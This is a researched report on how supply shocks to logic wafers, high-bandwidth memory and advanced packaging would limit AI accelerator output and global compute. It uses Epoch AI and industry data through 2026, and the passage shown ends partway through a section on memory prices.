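# How chip supply shocks would affect the world's AI computing capacity

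## How an AI accelerator is made and what a supply shock interrupts

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for training or running AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips, and large data centres run tens of thousands of them together. A chip supply shock is a sudden loss of part of the capacity to make or deliver chips, whether from an earthquake, a war, an export ban or a missing raw material. Accelerators are more exposed to such shocks than most goods because their production is so concentrated. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's supply, mostly in Taiwan. The main exception is the Chinese firm Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain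 and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

A supply shock's effect on the world's AI computing capacity depends on how many new accelerators would go unmade and how much the accelerators already in data centres could do in the meantime. Both depend on how a chip is made, how long that takes and where the work happens.

### From blank wafer to running server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators but have other companies manufacture them. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* estimates that the design stage takes a year or longer. A finished design is not lost when a factory stops, but it suits only one production process, because engineers work from specifications that the chip factory, or fab, supplies for its own process. A firm that lost access to TSMC's production could not simply send the same files to another manufacturer.

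Fabrication starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, etch the pattern into the material underneath, and repeat this layer by layer until the wafer carries trillions of transistors and the wiring between them. The sequence can take up to 1,400 steps. It takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, which Yinug wrote for the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) during the 2021 shortage. Those figures predate the 3 nm chips now in production, so the upper end is probably the safer guess for an accelerator.

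Accelerators need leading-edge wafers, which here means wafers made with processes of about 5 nm and below. (The number names a generation of technology and no longer measures any feature of the chip.) Epoch AI estimates, in the methodology for its data on chip components, that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity in this class, with low and high cases of 85% and 95%. Some of that capacity is in Arizona, where TSMC's first fab is ramping up 4 nm production. Monica Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that equipment would start arriving at the second Arizona fab in the fourth quarter of 2026 and at the third in September 2027. TSMC is also adding a 3 nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, which its chief executive, C. C. Wei, expects to reach volume production in the first half of 2027, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

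A finished wafer holds dozens of dies, the rectangles of circuitry that become individual chips. Testing them and sawing them apart takes one to four weeks. Typically, 50% to 85% of dies pass at these nodes, and the large dies used in accelerators fail more often than small ones.

Other companies make the memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies wired together vertically, and it sits beside the logic die so that data can reach the processor fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply essentially all of it. SK Hynix and Samsung operate mainly in South Korea, while Micron, an American company, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Memory wafers go through their own fabs, so Yinug's 12-week average is a rough guide to their timing, and stacking and testing take additional time. HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator and was probably the scarcest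 in late 2025.

Advanced packaging combines logic dies and HBM stacks in a single package. TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. The step takes about eight weeks, including final assembly and testing, and a failed package usually means scrapping its logic die and memory. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), which compares market concentration across the AI supply chain, finds that one firm does close to 90% of advanced packaging.

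The move to Arizona has also fallen short on packaging so far. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made in the United States. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* presents this as bringing the AI supply chain onshore. But the trade outlet I-Connect007 reported at about the same time that all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, so the American wafers had to go there to be made into usable chips. The packaging company Amkor is building a plant in Arizona that will probably open in 2027 or 2028. TSMC and Amkor have since signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging there (Joseph Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026).

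Adding the stages together gives 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, one to four in testing and sawing, and about eight in packaging, or roughly 23 to 32 weeks from blank wafer to finished accelerator. Yinug's own total for chips in general is up to 26 weeks, and ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives a range from 12 weeks to more than six months. This long production time governs how soon customers would notice a stoppage:

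- If a fab stopped starting new wafers but finished the ones inside, deliveries could continue for five months or more.
- If an accident ruined the wafers inside as well, only dies that had already left the fab would remain. By Epoch AI's estimate, a logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the sale of the accelerator.
- If the packaging lines halted with chips still on them, customers would get whatever stood finished in the warehouse and nothing more.

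Finished accelerators then go to system integrators, the firms that build servers and racks. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* describes how Nvidia negotiates with the final customer but ships its chips straight to these firms. Many of the largest, such as Foxconn and Quanta, are Taiwanese companies with plants in several countries. Assembly has become harder. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack as a single distributed accelerator in which every component runs near its limit. Assembly has no standard duration, and problems earlier in the supply chain can delay it. In 2024, after Nvidia and TSMC found a fault in the packaging of Blackwell chips, the first large Blackwell racks were delayed from early November to January, then brought forward to December.

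The last step is installation, mostly in the United States, which has received 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power rating of its chips. If a site's electricity supply isn't ready, the chips sit in storage, so installation time depends far more on the site than on the hardware.

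### Output, installed stock and pipeline

A flow is a quantity per unit of time, and a stock is a quantity that exists at one moment. The output of new accelerators per month or year is a flow. The installed stock is all the accelerators working in data centres on a given day. Output adds to it, while failures and retirements remove a share each year, the attrition rate:

*stock next year = stock this year × (1 − attrition rate) + capacity installed during the year*

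Losing a fab, a memory plant or a packaging line reduces only the number of new chips added to the stock. In an invented example, a stock of 100 units loses 5% a year to attrition and is due to gain 80 new units over the coming year. The stock would normally reach 175, but if nothing new arrived it would end at 95. The world would then have 5% less computing capacity than when the shock began and 46% less than it would otherwise have had. A claim about "lost compute" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which comparison it uses. The two figures differ widely for AI because the real stock has been growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts that stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s.

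The pipeline between output and stock consists of wafers in process, finished dies, completed packages, and servers in transit or waiting for power. Nvidia's accounts show part of this pipeline. In January 2026 the company held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at production cost: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of the total to GPUs and estimates that about 70% of the unfinished chips had already entered packaging.

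The inventory on a balance sheet is a poor guide to how much stock would be useful in a crisis. It leaves out wafers still inside TSMC's fabs and racks that customers have bought but cannot yet switch on, and it includes dies that could not be used if packaging stopped. Even finished goods do not always reach the market quickly. Nvidia reportedly ended 2025 with around 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock, probably meant for Chinese buyers once export approval came.

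### The H100-equivalent and what it leaves out

Accelerators differ widely in speed, so the usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

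This comparison uses specifications on paper, and its largest omission is memory. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but carries 141 GB of HBM against 80 GB, and each counts as one H100e. How fast a chip can fetch data limits much AI work, which is why Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls operations per second only half the story. The comparison also leaves out the links between chips. By an Epoch AI measure that includes memory and chip-to-chip communication, the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations. If designers responded to a memory shortage by putting less HBM in each package, output in H100e might hold steady while the accelerators performed worse.

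Numerical precision seems a smaller problem. Most chips speed up by about the same proportion when they work with shorter numbers, so the ratio between two chips rarely changes much. However, newer accelerators that handle 4-bit numbers have an advantage over the H100 that an 8-bit measure doesn't capture. Energy use is a bigger problem. Nvidia's B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, so two stocks with the same H100e can need very different amounts of electricity. In a long cutoff, operators would have to keep running old, inefficient chips that they would otherwise have replaced.

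Epoch AI's totals also include all delivered chips, installed or not, and do not subtract retired ones, so they probably overstate the installed stock somewhat. Most of its estimates have a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two.

### How shocks differ

The effect of a supply shock depends first on which input it removes. An accelerator needs a logic die, HBM and packaging, so completely losing any one of them stops output. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print leading-edge chips, but a halt in its deliveries would mainly prevent new fabs from opening. Existing fabs could keep running as long as they had spare parts and servicing.

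Akimitsu argues that the danger at such chokepoints is losing the input rather than paying more for it, since each input is a small part of the final product's cost. This applies even to HBM, which had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, because components are a small part of what buyers pay. Epoch AI puts the components of an H200 at $3,480, and the closely related H100 went on sale at about $34,000. Buyers could therefore absorb much higher memory prices, but they couldn't use an accelerator without memory.

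The effect of a supply shock also depends on the share of an input lost, but it isn't simply proportional to that share. Accelerator designers can outbid phone makers for some inputs, but other inputs have almost no other buyers to outbid.

How much a shock's duration matters depends on how much spare capacity factories have. A factory that normally runs at 80% of capacity can make up for a lost month by running harder afterwards. SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) treats anything above 80% as full use in the long run, and reports that fabs had run above 95% since December 2020. Leading-edge lines again have little slack. Monica Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported in September that demand exceeded supply for all three. Under those conditions, most of a lost month's output is not made up later.

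Finally, the effect of a shock depends on the state of the factory. An idle factory is intact but lacks power, materials or staff, and can restart when they return. A factory cut off from its customers may run normally but be unable to sell its products. Something like this happened in April 2025, when new US export rules stranded an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20 accelerators that Nvidia had built for the Chinese market. Making them had already used up wafers, memory and packaging. A cutoff can also free supply for other buyers. After the United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, American designers took up much of the supply that Chinese buyers had lost.

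Destroyed capacity takes far longer to recover. SIA puts the average time to build a fab at 18 to 24 months. An accelerator then spends five to seven months in production, so the first chips from a replacement fab would arrive roughly two to two and a half years after construction began, not counting the time needed to bring a new line up to good yields. Even that may be optimistic, since TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and was still ramping up the first fab there in mid-2026.

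### Why the evidence has to come from several places

No full cutoff of leading-edge chips has ever happened. The H20 and HBM restrictions affected particular products and buyers, and the Blackwell packaging fault caused a delay of weeks. Research on natural disasters offers some guidance. Akimitsu cites work by Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, especially when the input was specialised and hard to replace, as accelerator components are. But the finding concerns firms that lost a supplier, and accelerator buyers also own a large stock of working machines that a fab stoppage would not affect.

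An estimate for AI therefore has to combine different kinds of evidence. Production arithmetic can convert lost wafers into lost accelerators, given an assumption about who gets the remaining wafers. Records from interrupted factories show how quickly production lines recover, though from stoppages much smaller than the loss of Taiwan. Failure data from data centres help estimate how long the installed accelerators would last. The only evidence on what governments would decide in a crisis comes from war games, which can reveal options that planners had overlooked but not how likely any of them is.

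## Production arithmetic: which lost input limits accelerator output

An accelerator needs its parts in fixed proportions. A package designed for two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM can't use a third die in place of a missing stack, so the scarcest part determines how many accelerators come out. Economists call this a fixed-proportions model. For accelerators it takes this form:

*output = packaging yield × min(good logic dies ÷ dies per package, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package, packages the lines can start)*

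Here "min" means the smallest of the three numbers in the brackets. The input that gives this number is the binding input, and adding more of any other input would not raise output. The supply of good logic dies is the number of wafers times the dies per wafer times the share of dies that pass testing. Packaging yield is outside the brackets because when a package fails, its dies and memory are usually lost too. A fall in packaging yield therefore always reduces output, while a fall in die yield does so only if logic is the binding input.

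### The formula applied to Nvidia's B300

The B300 made up 63% of the AI chips Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip components. Each B300 has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, which hold 288 GB in total. Each die is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, so only about 60 fit on a wafer. If 70% pass testing, one wafer yields 42 good dies, enough for 21 accelerators. The full package is much larger, so only about 15 fit on a CoWoS wafer. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts the packaging yield above 98%.

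The table compares the inputs needed to make one million B300s with Epoch AI's estimates of world supply in late 2025. The dies and packages per wafer, the 70% die yield and the memory price of $15 per gigabyte are round-number assumptions.

| Input | Needed for one million B300s | World supply per month | Months of supply needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (5 nm class) | 49,000 | 213,000 | 0.2 |
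| HBM | 294 million GB, or $4.4 billion | $3.7 billion | 1.2 |
| CoWoS wafers | 68,000 | 66,000 | 1.0 |

A month's supply of HBM would have been enough for about 850,000 B300s, and a month's packaging capacity for about 970,000. On these numbers, HBM limited output and packaging had roughly 15% to spare. A month's logic wafers would have been enough for more than four million, but makers of phones, computers and other chips were using most of them.

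The ranking of HBM and packaging is sensitive to the assumed price of HBM. Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars, so a lower assumed price means more gigabytes. At $13 per gigabyte instead of $15, packaging would be the limiting input by a small margin.

### What losing 30% of each input would do

Suppose normal output is 100, HBM is binding, packaging could handle 115, and AI companies can outbid other buyers for logic wafers. A shock then removes 30% of one input:

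- **HBM:** output falls to 70, because there was no slack.
- **Packaging:** capacity falls from 115 to 80.5, and so does output. The first 13% of lost packaging capacity would have cost nothing.
- **Logic wafers:** output may stay at 100. AI companies would take a larger share of the remaining wafers, and makers of other chips would bear the loss. If every customer's allocation shrank by 30% instead, output would fall to as little as 70.

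When several inputs are lost at once, the scarcest one limits accelerator output. If supplies of HBM and packaging both fall by 30%, output falls to 70% of its previous level, the same as if only HBM had fallen. An earthquake that damaged both fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan could therefore reduce accelerator output by less than the sum of the two losses.

Recovery time also depends on which input was lost. While packaging is short, unused HBM piles up. Once the packaging lines are back at 115 units a month, they can use that surplus to produce 15 units a month more than normal, so a one-month packaging loss of 19.5 units would take about 1.3 months to make up. HBM plants that already run at full capacity can't make up lost output this way.

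### Which input was short in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's component data are the most detailed public attempt to supply the figures for this arithmetic across the whole industry. They cover accelerators designed by the American companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. To estimate demand for components, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips of each type the companies sold, mostly from their revenue. It shifts those numbers back by eight to ten weeks, to when manufacturers used the components, and adds chips that were still unsold or that export controls had stranded. It then multiplies the number of chips of each type by the wafers, packaging and memory that each chip requires.

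Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component differently. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up to include other manufacturers. For HBM, it divides a supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes year-end figures from industry reports and assumes steady growth between them.

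Epoch AI's estimates show the shortage moving from packaging to memory. The four designers took 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. After TSMC quickly expanded supply, the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds throughout 2024 to 97% by the end of 2025. They used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025.

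High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce because new AI chips needed far more of it than old ones. A B300 carries 3.6 times as much as an H100. The added demand exceeded the supply that US export controls had diverted from China. Nvidia's HBM purchases nearly tripled in a year, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the world market doubled.

The four designers' component costs rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI puts memory's share of component costs at 52% early in this period and 63% by the end. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and logic's stayed at 13–14%. Memory's growing share doesn't by itself show that it was the bottleneck, because each chip used more memory, which would have raised its share even with ample supply.

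A high share of supply is better evidence of a bottleneck, but it has a similar weakness. The 14–17% of CoWoS that the four designers didn't use in late 2025 includes idle capacity, purchases by other companies and error, so Epoch AI warns against reading it as headroom. If other companies were using most of it, a packaging loss would have cut output sooner than in the example above, which has 15% headroom.

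The annual totals are close to outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, against JP Morgan's 192,000, and accounted for 69% of the HBM market in 2025, against 68% from the market research firm TrendForce. The estimates differ more for Google's TPUs. JP Morgan's figure for 2025 is 96,000 CoWoS wafers and Epoch AI's is 81,000, though JP Morgan may be counting chips made for other companies. These checks are not fully independent, because most analysts start from the same company accounts and supply chain reports.

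### The dispute over logic wafers

Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that logic had been "a softer constraint" than HBM or packaging. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had reached an apparently opposite conclusion a day earlier. Its *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) ranks finished logic wafers, alongside memory, among the tightest constraints on AI chip supply and describes packaging as easing.

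Epoch AI and CNAS disagree mostly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI's data end in December 2025, whereas CNAS was writing about the spring of 2026. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3 nm lines were about 70% full in early 2025. They reached 100% late that year and sometimes exceeded it because TSMC postponed maintenance to run machines beyond their planned capacity. TSMC therefore had spare capacity for making logic chips during much of the period Epoch AI studied, but none by the time CNAS published.

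The move to 3 nm explains much of the change. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 5 nm-class process, while its Rubin chips and Google's TPU v7 use 3 nm. Epoch AI's figure of 10% pools both kinds of wafer, but a chip designed for one process can't use wafers made with the other. Only about 37% of the pool in 2025 was 3 nm. If all the four designers' wafers that year had been 3 nm, they would have taken about 27% of the 3 nm supply. Epoch AI predicted in the same publication that advanced logic would become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

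Epoch AI and CNAS differ over how freely AI companies can bid wafers away from other buyers. Epoch AI considers logic the softer constraint because AI companies could do this without waiting for new factories. CNAS says that long contracts have put some capacity out of reach at any price, and that TSMC reserves wafers for steady customers such as Apple even when others would pay more. It also cites reports that TSMC turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs. CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China, so it has some reason to stress scarcity, but TSMC's own comments support it on this point. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C. C. Wei ruled out sudden fourfold or fivefold price increases because customers could not survive them. If TSMC won't charge what the market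 would bear, it has to ration wafers in some other way.

This casts doubt on the output of 100 in the 30% example, which assumes that AI companies can buy back all the logic wafers they lost. If they could buy back only half, output would be about 85.

### The position in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, packaging was short again. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to limit customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival Intel technology, EMIB-T, that could meet some of the demand. Wei has an interest in sounding relaxed about a competitor, but other evidence also suggests a shortage. CNAS itself reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million because of limited CoWoS capacity, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes how Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips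 are straining packaging lines.

Other kinds of chips now compete for the same packaging lines. AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as browsing the web, make heavy use of ordinary processors (CPUs), and some new CPUs also need advanced packaging. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects this demand to raise AMD's share of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's. In a shock, accelerator designers could perhaps outbid CPU makers for packaging, but data centres that run agents need both kinds of chip.

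The shortage of 3 nm and 2 nm wafers that Chen reported in September had not eased by the time TSMC announced its results in October. Wei said then that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and could not say whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

In the spring, all three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out, Epoch AI expected the bottleneck to last through 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive said the shortage could continue until 2030. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* also finds that memory makers are struggling to expand fast enough.

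All three inputs probably had little spare capacity in late 2026. On this evidence, I would not name any one of them as the limit on the industry's output.

 The consequence for the example is clear enough, though: with no headroom, losing 30% of packaging would cut output to 70 rather than 80.5.

### What loosens the proportions, and how quickly

The fixed-proportions formula is most accurate in the first weeks of a shock, before companies have had time to draw on stored parts, change what goes into a package, or find another supplier.

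Stored parts help immediately but run out quickly. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions, the raw materials that Nvidia held in January 2026 included around $1.4 billion of HBM, enough for about two weeks of its consumption. Logic dies waiting for testing and sawing provide a similar buffer. Buyers with advance warning can build much larger stocks. In December 2024, just before the US export controls took effect, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese companies. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so those shipments could have supplied about 1.75 million of these chips.

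Designers could also put less memory in each package. Nvidia's B200 has eight stacks like the B300, but they are shorter and hold 192 GB in total. If HBM supply fell by 30% and Nvidia switched from B300s to B200s, the remaining memory would be enough for 50% more accelerators, and output would rise from 70% to 105% of its level before the shock. Memory makers would first have to build the shorter stacks, and packaging takes another eight weeks, so the change would probably take at least three months. A layout that no existing product uses would need a new design, which takes a year or longer. Either way, the accelerators would be worse at running large models.

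Memory makers can switch wafers from ordinary memory (DRAM) to HBM, but CNAS reports that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte. Switching would help if a shock hit memory fabs but spared the lines that stack and test HBM. New wafers would take about five months to reach customers inside finished accelerators.

Returning to an older accelerator could help if a shock hit 3 nm production lines but spared 5 nm ones. Because the design already exists, the delay would be the normal production time of roughly 23 to 32 weeks. Recently, however, capacity has moved toward newer chips. In March 2026, with H200 sales to China stalled, Nvidia shifted its TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin. TSMC is also converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm wafers, which eases the present shortage but leaves less 5 nm capacity to fall back on.

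Using other packaging companies would be a slower remedy. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) describes outside firms adding capacity, but *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that new equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Installation and testing take more time, so a year is a reasonable minimum. TSMC may also be the only company able to make the largest packages. In the October call transcribed in 张's *台积电法说会*, Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the size of the largest printable die, and that he believed no other company could.

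Logic is the hardest input to replace. Wei estimates that adopting a different manufacturer's process takes about five years, from test chips to volume production. According to CNAS, building a new fab takes two to four years. Smaller gains could come sooner. Fudzilla, a hardware news site, cites a JPMorgan estimate that TSMC could free 5,000 to 10,000 wafers a month of 3 nm capacity by late 2026 if it moved some of the work to idle older lines. That is 3% to 7% of world 3 nm supply at the end of 2025.

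### Flexible designs and second suppliers

Companies could also prepare for a shock by designing chips that serve several products. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues, 2023) simulates a firm that sells processors with 4, 8 and 16 cores. Deliveries vary at random around the number of chips the firm orders, and it pays a penalty for each chip it fails to supply. When each chip could meet only one kind of demand, the largest supply swings tested cut average profit by 63%.

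They then calculated how much of the lost profit different strategies would recover when only supply was uncertain:

- Selling larger chips as smaller ones, by disabling some of their cores, recovered nothing.
- Building large processors from several small dies recovered about 12%, after setting aside the savings from better yields.
- Buying every product from two independent suppliers recovered about 49%.

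Disabling cores failed because the firm had no surplus of large chips to convert when a shortfall hit all three chips equally. Small dies helped a little, since the firm could send the few it received to its most profitable product. Giving each product its own supplier did not improve average profit by itself, but recovered about 24% when the firm could also convert one product into another.

The percentages don't carry over to AI accelerators. The simulation used 22 nm processors, measured profit rather than the number of chips, and allowed for unexpected surpluses as well as shortfalls. It also assumed two interchangeable suppliers, whereas no manufacturer today is interchangeable with TSMC. The ranking is more useful. A flexible design can redirect the chips that arrive, but replacing missing chips requires another source. HBM buyers already have three sources. Given Wei's five-year timeline,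 a second supplier of leading-edge logic would help only if a designer had started working with it long before the shock.

### Substrates and other small inputs

The formula can include more than three inputs. Every package also needs a substrate, the small board that connects it to the rest of the server, and parts that deliver power. Epoch AI groups these as auxiliary components and estimates that they cost $250 to $800 per chip. Cheap parts can still run short and hold up production. In 2021, according to CNAS, carmakers left finished bodies on factory lots because they lacked chips worth a few dollars, and the industry lost an estimated $210 billion.

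Evidence about these parts is thin. An analyst on TSMC's October call listed ABF, the insulating film used in substrates, among the possible constraints on AI growth, and said lasers for networking equipment were in tight supply. Epoch AI's data give only the total cost of auxiliary parts, so they cannot show how much spare substrate capacity exists.

### How far to trust the arithmetic

Most of the numbers in the formula are analysts' estimates, and these can differ widely. For TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000, and the bank Mizuho raised its forecast for the year from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). The highest figure is more than 50% above the lowest, so headroom of 15% is far too small to detect with these estimates.

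Even Epoch AI's own estimates of the four designers' share of advanced logic in 2025 differ. Its methodology gives about 10%, while an earlier analysis gave 12%, partly because the earlier one assumed that logic dies were made 16 weeks before shipment rather than ten. The difference doesn't change the conclusion about logic in 2025. But for packaging and memory, where the designers' shares were close to 100%, a proportionally similar error could change which input appears to limit output.

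Contracts cause a different problem. They give each company its own allocation of wafers, memory and packaging, and therefore its own limiting input, whereas the formula treats the world's inputs as a single pool. Suppose one company has enough HBM for 60 accelerators and enough packaging for 50, while another has HBM for 40 and packaging for 50. Together they have enough of both for 100, but they will make only 90 unless they trade. Google's position in 2026 resembles this, because packaging reportedly limited its TPU production while much of the industry was short of memory.

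A shock to one memory maker or one packaging plant would widen such mismatches, since that supplier's contract customers would lose supply first. World totals therefore give the most accelerators companies could make if they shared inputs perfectly. TSMC and the memory makers already decide who gets scarce capacity, so they would largely determine how close output came to that maximum. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance its wafers between CPUs, GPUs and other AI chips.

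## Evidence from the 2025–2026 shortage: AI chips against phones and computers

If the supply of logic wafers fell, accelerator output would fall too unless other buyers gave up some of their wafers. Phones, PCs and AI servers use chips from the same TSMC production lines and the same three memory makers, and since late 2025 neither TSMC nor the memory makers have been able to meet all the demand. The shortage is the closest available test of which buyers lose supply.

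### AI's share of leading-edge wafers

Until recently, AI companies used only a small share of advanced logic production. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers' share was about 11% in 2024 and 2025. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four together.

That changed in 2026, when Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 joined Google's TPU v7 on TSMC's 3 nm process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast in March that AI would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include networking chips and the CPUs that work beside accelerators, which Epoch AI leaves out, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

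The rise is still large when measured on a common base. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산* (정, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm capacity will grow from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026. That makes about 1.8 million wafers in 2026, of which AI would take roughly 1.1 million. If 5 nm output stayed at its late-2025 rate, AI's 3 nm wafers alone would be about a quarter of combined 3 nm and 5 nm output, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips would add to that share.

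TSMC doesn't publish wafer counts by customer, but its revenue has moved the same way. High-performance computing, a category that covers accelerators as well as server and PC processors, rose from 58% of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 66% in the second quarter of 2026. Smartphones' share fell from 29% to 22%. In that second quarter, computing revenue grew by about $4.4 billion while phone revenue fell by about $0.4 billion. So AI companies seem to have gained share mostly by taking new capacity rather than wafers that phone makers already had.

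In a shock, AI companies would have no new capacity to take. The table shows what would happen if 30% of wafers disappeared and these companies tried to keep all of theirs.

| Year and process | AI's share before the loss | Cut that other buyers would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, 3 nm and 5 nm | 10% | 33% |
| 2026, 3 nm | 60% | 75% |
| 2027, 3 nm | 86% | 100%, and AI would still lose 19% |

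In 2025 AI companies could plausibly have made up such a loss by buying 3 nm wafers from other customers. If the forecast is right, those customers would have too few wafers by 2027 to cover the loss at any price.

### How many phones one accelerator displaces

A common rule of thumb is that one wafer yields about 600 phone processors or 60 accelerator dies. An accelerator with two dies therefore uses as much wafer capacity as about 20 phone processors.

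Current die sizes support this. Apple's A19 Pro measures 98.6 mm², according to Notebookcheck. About 620 fit on a wafer, excluding the unusable 3 mm rim and incomplete dies at the edge. The same wafer holds enough dies for 30 accelerators, so before defects, each accelerator takes up as much of a wafer as about 21 phone chips.

Defects raise the number of phone processors given up for each accelerator, because a single flaw can ruin a large die as easily as a small one. If 70% of accelerator dies pass testing, the same density of randomly scattered flaws would leave about 96% of phone processors intact. A wafer would then yield around 590 working phone processors or 21 working accelerators, which raises the rate to 28 phone processors per accelerator.

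Chiam and colleagues' estimates imply a much higher rate than twenty phones per accelerator. The researchers put phone makers' 3 nm allocation for 2026 at 437,000 wafers and calculate that a quarter of it could make about 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million TPU v7s. That is roughly six Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer, so one Rubin would displace about 90 phones. The most likely reason for the gap is that a Rubin also needs 3 nm silicon outside its own package, for the Vera CPU and the network switches. Poor early yields and wafers started too late in the year to become finished chips could also explain some of it. Twenty phones per accelerator is therefore better treated as a minimum.

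Diverting wafers from phones to AI chips could only partly offset a large loss of capacity. Losing 30% of 3 nm capacity would remove about 550,000 wafers a year, more than all the phone makers were due to receive.

Phone makers can compete with AI chip companies on wafer prices because wafers are a small cost for both. Epoch AI uses a price of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, or $34 per phone processor and $950 per accelerator. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported in June that 3 nm prices could rise by 15% in the second half of the year. That would add $5 to the cost of a phone and about $140 to the cost of an accelerator, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Neither buyer would cancel an order over increases this small, so TSMC has to choose between them.

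### Memory prices and the fall in phone and PC sales

Memory makers let prices rise much further than TSMC did. TSMC's Wei told analysts in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when his company's was 67.7%. The shortage has hurt consumer electronics mainly through memory.

HBM strains the memory supply because each gigabyte takes three to four times the wafer capacity of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues put HBM4, the newest generation, near the top of that range. There are several reasons for the difference:

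- Each die needs space for thousands of vertical connections and for the circuitry of a very wide data path, so it stores less than an ordinary die of the same size.
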